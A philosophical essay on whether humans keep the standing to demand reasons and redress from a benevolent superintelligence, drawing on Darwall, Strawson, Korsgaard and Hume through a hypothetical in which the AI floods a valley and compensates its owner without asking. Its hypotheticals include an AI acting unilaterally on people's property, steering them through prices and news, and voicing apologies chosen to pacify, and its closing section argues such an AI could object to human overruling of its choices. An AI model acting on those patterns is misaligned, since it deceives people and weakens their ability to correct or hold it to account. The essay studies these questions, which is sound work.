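# Whether humans could still demand reasons and redress from a superintelligence

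## What it is to have standing to make a demand

In moral philosophy, standing is the authority to make a valid demand of someone and to hold them answerable for it. A tenant who asks the landlord why the heating is off expects an answer as something owed, unlike a passer-by who asks the same question out of curiosity. Stephen Darwall (2007), in *Law and the Second-Person Standpoint*, argues that much of morality rests on this authority, and that rights, obligations and the respect people owe one another all come down to what they may demand of each other.

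Darwall's examples mostly involve people of broadly similar abilities, such as a sergeant and a private, or a couple and their grown daughter. A superintelligence would greatly exceed human ability in virtually every domain. If it were also benevolent and did its work well, it is not obvious that humans could still demand reasons from it, or redress (the repair, compensation or apology owed to a wronged person). Nor is it obvious what the demand would amount to if the superintelligence had anticipated and already settled it.

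### The trodden foot

Darwall gives the example of a woman who wants a man to get off her foot. He uses it to distinguish kinds of reason that people treat as the same in ordinary talk.

She might get him to see that she is in pain. If he feels any sympathy, her pain will strike him as a bad thing that somebody ought to end. Anyone in a position to help has that same reason to end it, and it falls to him only because he is so well placed to act. Philosophers call such reasons agent-neutral because one can state them without mentioning who is to act. She need not even speak to him, since overhearing a whimper would be enough, and he accepts nothing on her authority.

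Or she might demand that he get off her foot, either as the person whose foot it is or as a member of a moral community whose members hold one another to keeping off each other's feet. He can accept the reason her demand gives him only if he accepts that she has the authority to make it. He must then also accept that she will have grounds for complaint if he stays where he is. Darwall calls this a second-personal reason, a reason to act that exists only because someone has the authority to demand the act of you.

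When someone's pain and her demand both give you reason to do the same thing, it is hard to see how differently the two reasons work. Darwall (2006), in *The Value of Autonomy and Autonomy of the Will*, gives a case in which badness and demand have different implications. Suppose that seeing you meddle in Ann's choices would shock Bob so much that he would drop an identical plan to meddle in Carl's. The badness of meddling alone gives you no reason to prefer either option, because one piece of meddling happens either way. But Ann can demand that you leave her alone, and this gives you a reason not to meddle, whatever Bob then does to Carl.

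The last and most important character in the foot example is a man who never treads on anyone. He accepts a norm against it and treats that norm as the weightiest reason there could be, but he denies that anybody, God included, may demand that he comply. His position is odd, but Darwall thinks it is coherent, because no one has the standing to enforce some requirements. For example, reason requires people not to contradict themselves, but a stranger with inconsistent beliefs owes you no explanation unless the two of you have set out to work something through together. The man cannot consistently accept that anyone has a right to his care, so although he avoids treading on people's feet, he does not respect them as people who could call him to account.

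Darwall goes further and says that such a man could not even think himself morally obliged to keep off. This claim depends on a view Darwall takes from John Stuart Mill, that a duty is something others may exact from a person, like a debt. Someone who rejects Mill's view can still distinguish between following a norm and owing it to somebody to follow it.

### Four concepts in a circle

Darwall defines four concepts by way of one another. With A making the demand and B receiving it, they run as follows.

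- Practical authority: A has it over B if, and only if, B has a second-personal reason to comply with A's valid claims and is responsible to A for complying.
- Responsibility to someone: B is responsible to A if, and only if, A has the authority to make some valid claim on B, which gives B a second-personal reason to comply.
- Valid claim or demand: one that A's practical authority over B entitles A to make, so that B has a second-personal reason to comply and some responsibility to A for doing so.
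- Second-personal reason: one that consists in, or derives from, a valid claim by someone with practical authority over the agent, where the agent is accountable for complying.

Darwall calls standing "practical authority." Being responsible to a particular person or body means being answerable to them, which involves owing them an account of what one did and a response to their complaint.

Star and Delmas (2011) remark in *Three Conceptions of Practical Authority* that this sounds quite circular, and Darwall makes no apology for it. Circular definitions do little harm to a reader who already understands one of the terms, as most people who have felt wronged by someone do. The theory's bolder claim is that no set of premises that leaves these notions out can entail a conclusion that contains one of them.

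The scrupulous man is the best evidence for this. He grants that pain is bad and that the norm against causing it outranks everything else, yet he can deny without contradiction that anyone may demand his compliance, so what he grants cannot entail that they may. Premises about usefulness cannot entail it either. In an interview with Richard Marshall, Darwall distinguishes whether it would be desirable to treat someone as an authority from whether that person is one. Treating whoever shouts loudest as being in charge might calm a frightened crowd, but it would not give that person a right to anyone's obedience. Darwall does not think this refutes utilitarianism. A utilitarian just has to begin from some assumption about what people may claim of one another, such as equal attention to their preferences.

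Not everyone accepts that the circle is closed. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz held that authority is normally justified when people would better follow the reasons that already apply to them by obeying its directives than by working things out alone. A driver will probably do better over the years by obeying the speed limit than by judging the safe speed at every bend, and for Raz this is enough to give the limit its authority. If that is right, authority can come from facts about who gets things right. Star and Delmas side with Raz against what they take to be Darwall's strongest criticism of him.

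A superintelligence that knew better than any human about nearly everything would meet Raz's condition in nearly every area, except where deciding for oneself matters more than deciding well. On Darwall's view, the same knowledge would make it an excellent adviser but give it no right to command. But Raz's thesis concerns who may issue directives, and it leaves open what a person subject to them may demand when a decision leaves her worse off.

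### The flooded orchard

Suppose a benevolent superintelligence manages a region's water. It foresees a drought and, to prevent it, floods the valley where Mara has her orchard. Before she hears about the flood from anyone else, and without her asking, it gives her a full explanation, the deed to a better orchard, and an apology in the words she would have wanted.

A claim is what a person is in a position to demand as her due, whether or not she ever demands it. Claiming is making the demand. The reviewer of Darwall's 2006 book *The Second-Person Standpoint* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews says that, on his theory, some demands are "in force" among members of the moral community without anyone voicing them, and warns against reading him as if nothing second-personal happens until someone makes a demand. So Mara may well have had a claim against the agent before the water rose, even though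 she has done no claiming. Darwall also draws, however, on Joel Feinberg, a philosopher of rights who held that claiming is what gives rights their special significance.

If the flood wronged Mara, any of her neighbours may blame the agent, as members of the moral community. As the person wronged, Mara has the further authority to insist on compensation, waive the agent's duty to pay it, or forgive the agent. In the Marshall interview, Darwall finds the same division in the law and gives the two cases against O. J. Simpson as an example. The people of California brought the murder charge, while the estate of Nicole Brown Simpson and the parents of Ronald Goldman brought the civil suit. Tort law, which covers civil wrongs of this kind, lets the injured party decide whether to press for compensation, but Mara received hers before she had made that decision.

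So far the agent has acted as we would expect of someone who considers himself answerable to Mara. We would expect the same of the scrupulous man if he added a norm of generous repair to his norm about feet. Mara cannot tell from anything in the package which of the two she is dealing with.

### What a demand takes for granted

To tell them apart, we have to look at what the agent can do with a demand. Darwall contrasts holding someone responsible with giving advice. You can be right to tell a friend that taking her medicine is good for her even if she will never see why, and you can reasonably say "Trust me." But it makes no sense to hold someone responsible for acting on a reason that he could not appreciate even after you had pointed it out.

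Darwall's sergeant, who orders a private to do ten push-ups, has to assume something similar. She outranks him, and she can put him in detention if he refuses. But if she takes herself to be giving an order, she must suppose that he can accept it as valid and do the push-ups for that reason, whether or not he could escape the detention. When she blames him for refusing, she supposes that he could see for himself that he was to blame. The ability she credits him with is second-personal competence: the ability to recognise a valid demand, act on it because it is valid, and hold oneself to it. (Darwall goes on to argue that everyone who has this competence shares an equal basic standing, rank notwithstanding.)

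Mara plainly has standing to make a demand. The superintelligence is a harder case, because nothing it did for her required such standing. An agent could predict and meet each of her demands the way a mechanic prevents a breakdown, without ever treating a demand as valid. We can't be certain about other humans either. In *Morality from the Second-Person Standpoint*, Dall'Agnol (2006) asked Darwall about a person who seems to be acting freely but is under hypnosis. Darwall replied that we cannot intelligibly hold such a person responsible, and that whenever we hold anyone responsible we are "making a bet" on their freedom. A long record supports that bet with other people, but we would have no record of that kind with a superintelligence.

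Demands also show up in feelings, and here Darwall builds on Strawson's lecture *Freedom and Resentment* (1962). Strawson observed that having a hand trodden on may hurt just as much when the other person slips while trying to help as when they do it in contempt, but only the contempt brings full resentment. He called resentment a reactive attitude, a response to the good or ill will that other people show in what they do. Indignation is its counterpart on someone else's behalf, and guilt is what the wrongdoer feels. These feelings rest on a demand for a certain regard, and Strawson tied the two very closely: "The making of the demand is the proneness to such attitudes."

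Excuses change these attitudes in two ways. "He didn't know" and "it was the only way" remove our resentment over this injury, but we still expect regard from the agent. "He's only a child" exempts him, for the time being, from resentment altogether. We then shift to what Strawson called the objective attitude, in which we see another human being as somebody to manage, handle, cure or train. We can negotiate with someone we see this way, but we can only pretend to quarrel or reason with them.

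The agent's explanation to Mara presumably amounts to "it was the only way". If she accepts that plea, her resentment may go away, but she still treats the agent as a party that owes her regard. The agent could also take the objective attitude toward Mara. Strawson allowed that this attitude may include pity and even some kinds of love, so a benevolent agent might care a great deal about Mara while seeing her only as someone to handle well. Its perfectly worded apology might be an acknowledgement, or it might be the wording it predicted would calm her fastest.

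### Moral status, power and the right to sue

Moral status is one of three ideas easily confused with standing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status*, a being has moral status if it matters morally, to some degree, for its own sake. An animal has it if there is some reason to spare it suffering for its own sake. On the ordinary view, infants have full moral status even though they cannot make demands in the relevant sense. They may still have rights. Darwall allows in the Dall'Agnol interview that trustees could make claims on behalf of beings who lack the competence to make their own.

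A person can have full moral status and still be overruled for her own good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a seven-year-old, who is usually thought to have full status but whom adults may treat paternalistically in some respects. Darwall argues that parents may give a small child's protest against a healthy food little or no weight in itself, so long as they attend to her welfare. But if they still press broccoli on her when she is middle-aged, they fail to respect her, because she can demand to make that choice herself. This is so even if they have considered how much her independence contributes to her happiness and are right that she would be better off eating it.

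This is why a superintelligence's benevolence does not settle whether humans have standing to make demands of it. People usually complain that paternalists are often mistaken, but that complaint would not apply to an agent that knew Mara's interests better than she did. She could matter enormously to it for her own sake and still, like the small child at the table, lack the standing to make demands of it.

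Standing also differs from power. Darwall borrows the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's distinction between obligating people, which takes authority, and obliging them, which a gunman can do. A boxer respects an opponent's left jab without thinking it has any authority over him. As Star and Delmas put Darwall's view, a powerless person may still have a valid claim that others respect her rights. Raz, however, thought that a political authority can hardly be legitimate without some actual power over its subjects, since much of its point is to get people to coordinate.

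Force can be justified without involving authority. Raz's example, which Star and Delmas quote, is knocking out people with a dangerous disease and locking them up to protect the public. This might be right, but it would not be an exercise of authority over them. Flooding the valley could be a similar case. Even if the agent was right to do it, we cannot infer that it had authority over Mara or that she has nothing to complain of.

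Lawyers use "standing" more narrowly, for the right to bring a case before a court. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Standing to Sue*, a plaintiff in an American federal court must have suffered a distinct injury that is fairly traceable to the defendant's conduct and that the court is likely to be able to redress. The Supreme Court's wording, which *American Constitutionalism* reprints, requires the injury to be "concrete and particularized" and actual or imminent. Campbell and Parekh (2025), in *Standing*, quote the English rule for judicial review, which requires the applicant to have a "sufficient interest" in the matter. Mara might fail the American test because she already owns a better orchard and a judge could find nothing left to put right. She could still have moral standing to ask the agent why it drowned the old one.

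### Three questions about Mara

Whether the gap in ability cancels Mara's standing depends on what standing requires. She could not have managed the region's water, and she may be unable to check the explanation she received. Neither fact counts against her if standing requires only second-personal competence, but both may if it requires her to be roughly as capable as the other party.

Darwall defines practical authority and responsibility so that each implies the other. If the agent cannot be responsible to Mara, then she has no authority over it, however competent she is. The agent could lack this responsibility without being stupid or malicious. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews wonders why a reasoner that never takes up the second-person standpoint should count as missing something, when it might just be a different form of rational agent.

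Mara would hardly lose her standing to make demands just because the agent settled everything after one flood without being asked. But suppose it treats everyone in the region this way for fifty years, and her grandchildren grow up without ever having to ask it for a reason. They might have the same authority she had but never learn to use it, or at some point it might no longer make sense to say that they have it.

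## The view that standing is equal however unequal the abilities

On Darwall's view, Mara and the superintelligence would have the same basic authority to make demands of each other, as long as both had second-personal competence. It would make no difference that one of them can manage a region's water and the other cannot. An office or a rank can give someone further authority on top of this, but nobody has more of the basic kind than anybody else. (Darwall treats competence as a threshold here, and people who tie standing to comparable ability would object.)

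Many philosophers assume that persons are equal in roughly this sense. Darwall tries to show that anyone who makes a demand of another person has already accepted that equality, even if they would deny it.

### From a demand to equality

With A making the demand and B receiving it, the argument goes like this.

1. When A holds B answerable for doing something, A expects B to do it because the demand is valid, and not out of fear of what A will do otherwise.
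2. B can meet this expectation only if B is able to recognise the demand as valid and act on it for that reason.
3. B must also be able to hold himself to it, which means making the same demand of himself and accepting that he is to blame if he fails.
4. So A has to credit B with the authority to make that demand of himself. This authority cannot come from any special position that A occupies, because B does not occupy it.
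5. B must therefore have it simply as a free agent who can deal in demands. A is an agent of that kind too, so A has to suppose that they share this authority and share it equally.

Darwall calls the idea behind the first three steps "Pufendorf's point", after the seventeenth-century philosopher Samuel Pufendorf. He calls the rest "Fichte's point", after Johann Gottlieb Fichte, who wrote in the 1790s about one free agent's "summons" to another.

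The first step excludes many ordinary ways of getting people to do things, which Darwall calls "goading". Schaab explains in *Kant and the Second Person* that goading relies on what the other person already finds desirable or undesirable. You could offer a man money to get off your foot, or threaten to scream until he did, and either might work even if he thought you had no right to complain.

The argument concerns what A must accept to make a demand, and A could be wrong to accept it. Darwall asks separately whether the practice of making demands might be "rationally optional, or worse, illusory". He answers that we have no more cause to doubt second-personal reasons than any other reasons for action, since the leading theories of reasons allow for them. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews thinks this is too quick, because a theory can allow for something without explaining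 how it is possible.

### Why God cannot be the only authority

God is the closest thing in older philosophy to a benevolent superintelligence. He is supposed to mean well and to be far more knowledgeable and powerful than we are. Pufendorf thought that our moral obligations come from God's commands, but not from his power to punish.

Lerm (2015), in *Moral reasons of our own*, examines the passages from Pufendorf that Darwall relies on. Pufendorf wrote that coercion points to "some object of terror" and "shakes the will with an external force". A person under an obligation may face the same penalty, but he has to acknowledge that it "falls upon him justly", and he blames himself as well as fearing what will happen. Lerm had trouble finding some of this wording in the translations, but thinks the distinction is sound whether or not Pufendorf drew it in these terms. Lerm adds that the Last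 Judgement cannot be meant to correct people's behaviour, because on the usual story God judges them after their lives are over, or even at the end of time.

Darwall uses this against Pufendorf. If God really holds people answerable, and doesn't just frighten them into obeying, he must suppose that they can hold themselves answerable. They then have some authority of their own, at least over themselves. Darwall argues that if they have it because they are free and rational, they also have the same authority to make demands of one another.

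Pufendorf distinguished mutual obligations from non-mutual ones. On his account, human beings owe God absolute obedience, and God owes them nothing in return. Lerm reads Darwall as arguing that this one-way obligation is incompatible with Pufendorf's own account of what it is to be obligated. Stern (2014), in *Darwall on Second-Personal Ethics*, reports a second tension that Darwall later found in Pufendorf. God supposedly commands people to be sociable, which includes recognising each other's dignity and rights. But if only God has authority, other people have no such status for us to recognise.

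This argument works best against the claim that only God has authority. A believer could give up that claim and still hold that God has much more authority than we do, or that he answers to none of his creatures. But the argument is at least a problem for any agent, however wise and powerful, that wants to hold others answerable while denying that they have any authority.

### The sergeant's authority and the private's

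An army is a good test of whether shared competence implies equal authority, because military authority is real and very unequal. A sergeant can order a private to do push-ups, but not the other way around.

Darwall imagines that the sergeant sees the private about to disobey and reminds him that she can put him in detention. Because she has that authority, she is warning him of a penalty he would deserve. If she made the same threat a year after leaving the army, she would only be trying to force him, and he would have every right to complain. The serving sergeant has to accept that the two cases differ, or her own reminder is also only a threat. By accepting this, she also accepts that the private has a will of his own, which nobody may coerce without authority.

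Korsgaard (2007), in *Autonomy and the Second Person Within*, explains what a commander and a soldier share. The commander addresses the soldier as a person who happens to be a soldier under her command. He doesn't share her military authority, but they are both members of the moral community, and as members they can both see why his being a soldier gives him a reason to obey. She can only give orders that he could accept without giving up his dignity as a free and rational being.

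Equal standing is compatible with great inequality in other respects. Darwall concludes that anyone who claims authority over others must be able to justify it to them in a way that respects their equal standing as persons. A superintelligence might hold an office that let it give Mara instructions about water but did not let her instruct it in return. It would still have to be able to justify to her both the office and how it used that office.

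The argument may not establish even this much. In 2007 the journal *Ethics* published objections to Darwall's book by Korsgaard, R. Jay Wallace and Gary Watson, together with Darwall's reply. Watson objected that Darwall's premises do not entail that we are all equally accountable to one another, and Lerm agrees. If the private can hold himself to the order, he has authority over himself, but it does not follow that he has any over the sergeant. Lerm uses an example against a similar argument in Kantian ethics. You and I each have a reason to breathe because we each have lungs, but this gives me no reason to breathe for you.

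Darwall's law article of the same year provides the basis for an answer. The sergeant supposes that the private can come to see that he is to blame. When he does, he judges himself from a point of view he shares with her and everyone else in the moral community. If he can speak about his own conduct from that point of view, it would be strange if he could not speak about hers in the same way.

Someone who believes in hierarchy could make the strange claim that the shared point of view itself contains the rule that privates answer to sergeants and sergeants never answer to privates. Darwall's argument is weakest here. It gives good support to the private's authority to ask why he should obey, but less to the idea that he and the sergeant have the same basic authority over each other.

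### Superiors and inferiors who agree

Korsgaard describes a commander and a soldier who both think it is simply good for inferiors to obey superiors. In their view, rank justifies the commander's orders and the soldier's submission, and makes the soldier accountable for obeying. They give and follow orders sincerely without supposing that they are equals. A human and a superintelligence could be in the same position if both believed that lesser minds ought to obey greater ones.

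Darwall would usually respond that the desirability of an act does not by itself give anyone the authority to insist on it. Korsgaard anticipates this and replies that the pair in her example believe rank authorises demands, rather than merely making obedience desirable.

A better answer starts from a remark in Darwall's *Reply to Korsgaard, Wallace, and Watson* (2007), which Pauer-Studer quotes in *The Moral Standpoint* (2010). Darwall says that moral reasoning must follow a formal principle like Kant's categorical imperative if it is to bring us to conclusions we can be responsible for reaching. (Kant's principle tells us to act only on maxims we could at the same time will as universal laws.) If the authority of rank were just a fact about value, a soldier might fail to notice it through no fault of his own, and his commander could hardly blame him. To blame him, she needs a reason he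 could have worked out from the bare idea of people making demands of one another. It does not seem that he could work out "superiors may command" from that idea, and the same would be true of "the more intelligent may command".

Pauer-Studer charges Darwall with assuming what he needs to prove. Her example is a case he takes from Kant, in which a prince threatens to execute a man unless he gives false testimony against someone honourable. According to Kant, the man knows that he can refuse because he knows that he ought to. Darwall adds that if the man ought to refuse, others may hold him responsible for refusing, and so he must have been able to reason his way to that conclusion. Darwall calls it "common ground" that the man has this obligation, but Pauer-Studer points out that the obligation was supposed to emerge from reasoning between persons. Spelling out the preconditions of blame,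 she argues, doesn't show that the reasoning takes any such form. She adds that if the reasoning just consists in applying Kant's principle, a solitary person could do it, and Darwall's view hardly differs from the ordinary Kantian one.

Schaab reports that Darwall answered the second complaint in 2007 by saying that the second-person standpoint is a version of the first-person one. The man facing the prince thinks the matter through by himself. Darwall denies only that the man could conclude he has an obligation if he left out his place among people who can hold one another to account.

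Darwall can concede part of the charge that he begs the question. On his own account, an argument for equal authority has to start from second-personal premises. He addresses people who already make demands of each other and blame each other, and argues that this commits them to accepting equal authority. Nearly everyone we know does these things, but a superintelligence might not.

### Wrongs without demands

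As Stern tells it, Wallace objected that one person can wrong another without flouting any demand. *Moral Obligation* (2022) attributes to Wallace the rival view that obligations are tied from the start to the claims other people have against us, and are not founded on the authority to make demands. Wallace allows that a person who suffers such a wrong has a privileged basis for complaint, which makes blame legitimate. Darwall replied in a later essay that to blame someone is already to make a demand of him, so Wallace's account assumes the authority to make demands.

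Stern thinks this leaves open whether the standing to demand explains the obligation or the obligation explains the standing. He imagines someone walking past a man who is in terrible pain because another man is standing on his foot. The passer-by could easily help, and he would wrong the sufferer by walking on. Perhaps the sufferer could also demand his help. But the passer-by might stop because he sees that he would be wronging the man, without thinking of any demand, and Stern sees no reason to deny that he has responded to an obligation. Stern also thinks we can owe it to a dog to take it to the vet, although a dog cannot demand anything.

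Mara would still have her complaint about the orchard whichever of them is right. But the dispute affects what we can say about an agent that never exchanges demands with her, because on Wallace's account she has her claims whether or not anyone deals with people in that way.

### When the other party knows best

If Mara has equal standing, that standing should count for something even when the superintelligence is right about what would be good for her. Darwall's example of the parents who press broccoli on their middle-aged daughter is about the same situation.

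Darwall gives the daughter two ways to object. She can try to persuade her parents that she would be better off making her own decisions about food. They love her, so this may move them, but it is a point about her welfare, which they can weigh against the benefits of green vegetables. Or she can tell them to back off. She is then claiming the authority to decide, and she doesn't have to win an argument about nutrition first.

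Parents who weigh their daughter's independence against her diet before deciding for her have had, in Darwall's words, "one or two thoughts too many". Their mistake is to treat the decision as theirs. Darwall credits the philosopher Seana Shiffrin with the observation that a paternalist puts his own judgement in place of the other person's, and so fails to respect her as an equal. Parents can do this without force, and he thinks it is objectionable even to keep urging her to eat broccoli after she has protested. Apologising would acknowledge her authority, and they would owe her the apology even if the broccoli did her good.

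John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* that individuals may be the best judges of what will bring them pleasure. This argument would be very weak against a superintelligence, but Darwall's view does not depend on it.

He has a further reason for thinking that superior knowledge does not confer a right to command. When we decide what to believe, we should give more weight to more reliable people and discount a witness's word once we learn that he is unreliable, because the authority of testimony ultimately depends on its accuracy. A superintelligence could therefore have enormous authority over what Mara should believe about droughts, or about broccoli, but making demands on her conduct requires a different kind of authority, which reliability does not supply. Stern reports Darwall's example of an expert in Chinese cooking, whose instructions you would be wise to follow in the kitchen but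 who has no standing to insist that you do.

This protects Mara only up to a point. Darwall says that people may demand to make their own choices "within certain limits", and while the daughter's diet is her own affair, the region's water is not only Mara's. If the agent flooded the valley to save other people from drought, it was not being paternalistic, so she needs a different complaint about the flood. The new orchard fits the example better. The agent chose it for her without asking, because it had worked out that she would be better off there. Like the parents, it may have been right about what was good for her.

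### A superior that only manages

Darwall's argument applies to any agent that makes demands, so whether it applies to a superintelligence depends largely on how the superintelligence would deal with people. Suppose it blamed Mara for secretly diverting water at night. Darwall, as quoted by Schaab, says that blame comes with "an implicit RSVP". The superintelligence would be calling on her to answer for what she did, and it would have to assume that she could see the fault for herself. If it merely thought her stupid, it would be asking nothing of her. If it gave her orders, and meant them as orders, it would be in the same position as the sergeant.

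Bargaining is less straightforward. If the agent raised its offer until Mara agreed to leave the valley, it might only be goading her. But if it promised her the deed to another orchard in return for leaving, and she left, she could then demand the deed. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives a similar case, in which one person delivers ten guns in exchange for a promise of ten pounds of butter. On Darwall's view, the person who promised the butter is accountable to the other for delivering it. An agent that makes real agreements gives the other party some authority over what it does, even if it is much cleverer.

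But a superintelligence may not need to blame people, give them orders or promise them anything. It could manage the inhabitants of the region much as an engineer manages a river. It could get people to do what it wanted by adjusting prices or deciding what news reaches whom, without making any demands. The first step of Darwall's argument would then not apply.

Korsgaard raised this worry about human beings, asking why anyone has to take up the second-person standpoint at all. Darwall replies that it is very hard to avoid, and points out that even Stalin was given to resentment and rationalisation. But he admits that avoiding it would not be incoherent. An agent with a completely different psychology might find it easy to avoid.

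One reply open to a defender of Darwall is that the agent will find it difficult to stay out of the second-person standpoint if it talks to people. In a footnote, Korsgaard says that she is tempted to extend the argument to all talk that we expect the listener to understand, as opposed to chattering at a pet. She suggests that telling someone something is a kind of command to think certain thoughts. The superintelligence would then have addressed Mara as soon as it sent her an explanation. Darwall himself could not go this far, because he holds that someone who only gives advice makes a claim on the other person's beliefs but no direct claim on her conduct. An explanation is like advice in this respect.

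The apology is harder to explain away. Darwall says that a person who apologises makes himself answerable to the other and acknowledges her authority to hold him responsible. If the agent apologised sincerely, it accepted Mara's standing, and if it only chose words that would calm her, it deceived her about what it was doing. Korsgaard finds lying to people and giving orders to slaves especially perverse, because both use a person's ability to understand as a tool. A manager that wanted to avoid Darwall's conclusion without deceiving anyone would have to stop apologising.

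The defender's boldest reply is that Mara's standing never depended on whether the agent addressed her. Darwall writes that "not even universal disrespect can destroy the dignity of free and rational persons". He holds that someone who never takes up the second-person standpoint fails to see reasons that still apply to them. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews doubts that such an agent is missing anything and compares it to a red oak, whose inability to move about or feel is not a defect.

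The comparison with the oak is unfair in one respect, because the agent, unlike an oak, flooded a valley. Still, Darwall cannot support his reply with the argument from address, which shows only what those who make or accept demands have to suppose. *Rights and the second-person standpoint* finds a related dilemma in his theory. Darwall says that addressing a demand to someone gives them a reason they would not otherwise have had, and that all moral obligation works this way. If the agent already has a duty to Mara before she says anything, her demand seems only to point it out, as advice would. If her demand creates the duty, the agent had none when it opened the sluices. Darwall replies that the moral community's demands are in force even when no one voices them. But then we need some reason to think that the agent belongs to that community.

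The reviewer distinguishes two kinds of "we". Three people on the same street can each say "we are in a snowstorm" without having anything to do with one another, whereas two people can play patty-cake only if each takes the other to be playing too. Darwall's moral community needs the second kind of "we", but people living under a superintelligence that only manages them might share only the first kind with it.

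A defender might do better here to borrow from Darwall's critics. On Wallace's view, Mara has claims against the agent whether or not anyone makes demands. Korsgaard thinks that any agent who can step back and ask whether it has a good reason to act already gives itself commands and answers to itself, and so has a second person within it. A superintelligence that asked itself whether it should flood the valley would be such an agent. But Korsgaard concedes that this shows only that an agent owes it to itself to treat others in a certain way. She says we still need the second-personal reason to show that the agent owes this to Mara.

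By making a demand, Mara can at least force the agent to take a position on her standing. If the agent accepts her demand as valid, it has accepted her authority, since Darwall's argument applies to those who acknowledge demands as well as to those who make them. If it argues that she has no right to this particular thing, it still treats her as someone whose claims call for an answer. It avoids recognizing her standing only if it treats what she says as a disturbance to be calmed, as a nurse might treat the shouting of a delirious patient.

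### Claims in the other direction

Darwall ties standing to competence and does not restrict it to humans. Mara cannot hold the superintelligence answerable without supposing that it can recognise a valid demand and hold itself to one. By Darwall's argument, she then has to accept that it can also make valid demands of her.

The superintelligence's claims on human beings could be quite ordinary. It could insist that Mara keep her side of a bargain. If her neighbours wrecked its pumps, it could blame them, and if the damage wronged it personally, it would be the one to decide whether to forgive them. It could also object to paternalism. People who overruled its choices about its own affairs because they thought they knew what was good for it would be like the parents with the broccoli, but with less excuse. Its greater intelligence would make its claims neither weightier nor lighter than Mara's.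 Anyone who wanted to hold such an agent answerable to human beings but insisted that we could never owe it anything would be claiming for humanity the one-way authority that Pufendorf claimed for God.

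## The view that standing depends on comparable power or ability

Darwall treats second-personal competence as a threshold, so on his view it makes no difference to standing that a superintelligence would far exceed it.

Some philosophers think a large gap in power or ability matters a great deal to standing. David Hume held that people owe justice only to those who can make trouble for them. The bioethicist Daniel Wikler argued that how able you must be to run your own life depends on how able everyone else is. Following the political philosopher Philip Pettit, Robert Sparrow argues in *Friendly AI will still be our master* (2023) that people who live under a power they cannot check are unfree, however well it treats them. What Mara stands to lose depends on which of these claims is true, though people discussing superintelligence easily confuse them.

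### Creatures that cannot make us feel their resentment

Hume thought that justice, by which he mostly meant the rules of property and promising, exists because it is useful. In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), he supported this by imagining conditions in which it would stop being useful. If every person could survive and reproduce alone, for instance, nobody would gain from rules about what belongs to whom.

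Hume then imagines a species of rational creatures living among us who are so much weaker, in body and mind, that they could never resist us or make us feel their resentment. He thinks humanity would require us to give them "gentle usage", but justice would not restrain us. In his view, they would have no rights or property, and would keep their possessions only by our permission.

Hume's reason is that "no inconvenience ever results" from using a power so secure. Two people of roughly equal strength can make each other miserable, so both gain by settling who owns what. Someone who can take whatever he likes without suffering for it gains nothing by agreeing to rules.

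Hume put humans in the stronger position. Zagorac (2015), in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*, reports the political philosopher Brian Barry's remark that we could find ourselves in the weaker position if we met a species with advanced technology. Barry thought that on Hume's view justice would then lapse at once, even between humans. That seems too strong, since two farmers would still be evenly matched and need to agree on a boundary. But justice would lapse between the farmers and the more advanced species.

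If Hume is right, Mara held her orchard by the superintelligence's permission, which it then withdrew. On his view, the new orchard and the explanation are very good examples of "gentle usage", but they are not compensation, because she had no right to the old orchard against the superintelligence.

This conclusion is unattractive, but the reasoning behind it is not stupid. Hume compares property to superstition. A man pronounces a few words and his coat becomes mine, though inspecting the coat would reveal no change. Property is more than superstition, he thinks, because society could not survive without it. Insisting on a property right that no longer served any purpose would therefore be superstitious, like refusing to eat chicken on a Friday.

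He also suggests a reason based on knowledge rather than power. The most obvious way to distribute land would be to give the most to the most virtuous, but people would never agree on who the most virtuous were. An "infinitely intelligent" being that decided each case separately could distribute land this way. So fixed rules of property are partly a way of coping with human ignorance, and a superintelligence that knew who would make the best use of each piece of land might have little need for them.

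But a rule protecting Mara's orchard would be extremely useful to Mara, and useless only to the agent. Hume explains justice by the interest of society as a whole, so he can leave out Mara's interest only if she is outside the society, which is what he set out to prove. He could reply that he is describing which rules would take hold, and that no rule takes hold unless the people who must keep it have some motive to do so. But that would make his claim a prediction about how the strong will behave rather than an account of what they owe.

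### Hume's warning, on Baier's reading

Annette Baier (1980), in *Hume on Resentment*, reads Hume's passage in roughly this way. The weaker creatures can obey, hand over their possessions and resent their position, so their dealings with their masters look social, but they take no part in making the conventions that create rights and duties. Baier points out that children take no part in making laws either, yet the laws adults agree on may give them rights. A convention can therefore protect those who had no say in it. She thinks the most charitable reading is that the weaker creatures cannot depend on the conventions of the strong to protect them. They are at their superiors' mercy, and may resent this but cannot change it.

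Baier thinks Hume had women in mind. His earlier *Treatise of Human Nature* did not make equality of power a condition of justice, but it had a chapter on chastity and modesty, which society demanded especially of women. The chapter raised the question of whether women could be parties to the conventions that put these obligations on them, or whether men had made them among themselves.

Right after describing his imaginary species, Hume writes that men in many nations keep women in something like slavery and deny them all property, but that women are commonly able to "break the confederacy" by their tact and charm. He also says that in the European conquest of the Americas, a sense of superiority "tempted us to imagine ourselves on the same footing" with the people there as with animals. The word "imagine" suggests he thought the Europeans were wrong, and in both cases the weaker party was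 less helpless than the stronger one liked to believe.

Mara cannot count on anything like that, because the superintelligence really would be superior to her and she is unlikely to charm it. Zagorac mentions Simon Hope's reading, on which Hume speaks of a separate "species" because human beings are never that unequal to one another. This is reassuring about women and conquered peoples, but it doesn't help Mara, because a superintelligence would not be human.

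Baier's reading leaves room for Mara to have a claim. If Strawson was right that being prone to resentment already amounts to making a demand, Hume's creatures make demands all the time and lack only a way to impose consequences on those who ignore them.

Zagorac doubts that humanity, in Hume's sense, would protect such creatures well. Humanity depends on sympathy, and she argues that people can feel for almost anyone but mostly act for those close to them. A truly benevolent superintelligence might do much better, since it would not forget about Mara just because she lived far away. But even perfect humanity would give her less than justice does, because it gives her no claim that she could insist on or waive, just as sympathy gives none to the woman with the trodden foot. As Zagorac notes, we can feel humanity toward someone who does not know that we exist.

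### Gauthier's bargain

David Gauthier, in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), turned the Humean idea into a theory of rational bargaining. He argued that people who cared only about their own interests would accept the constraints that leave each of them better off than they would be if nobody kept any. A rational agent has reason to keep such terms with partners whose cooperation benefits it, and those partners must have abilities that complement its own or roughly match them.

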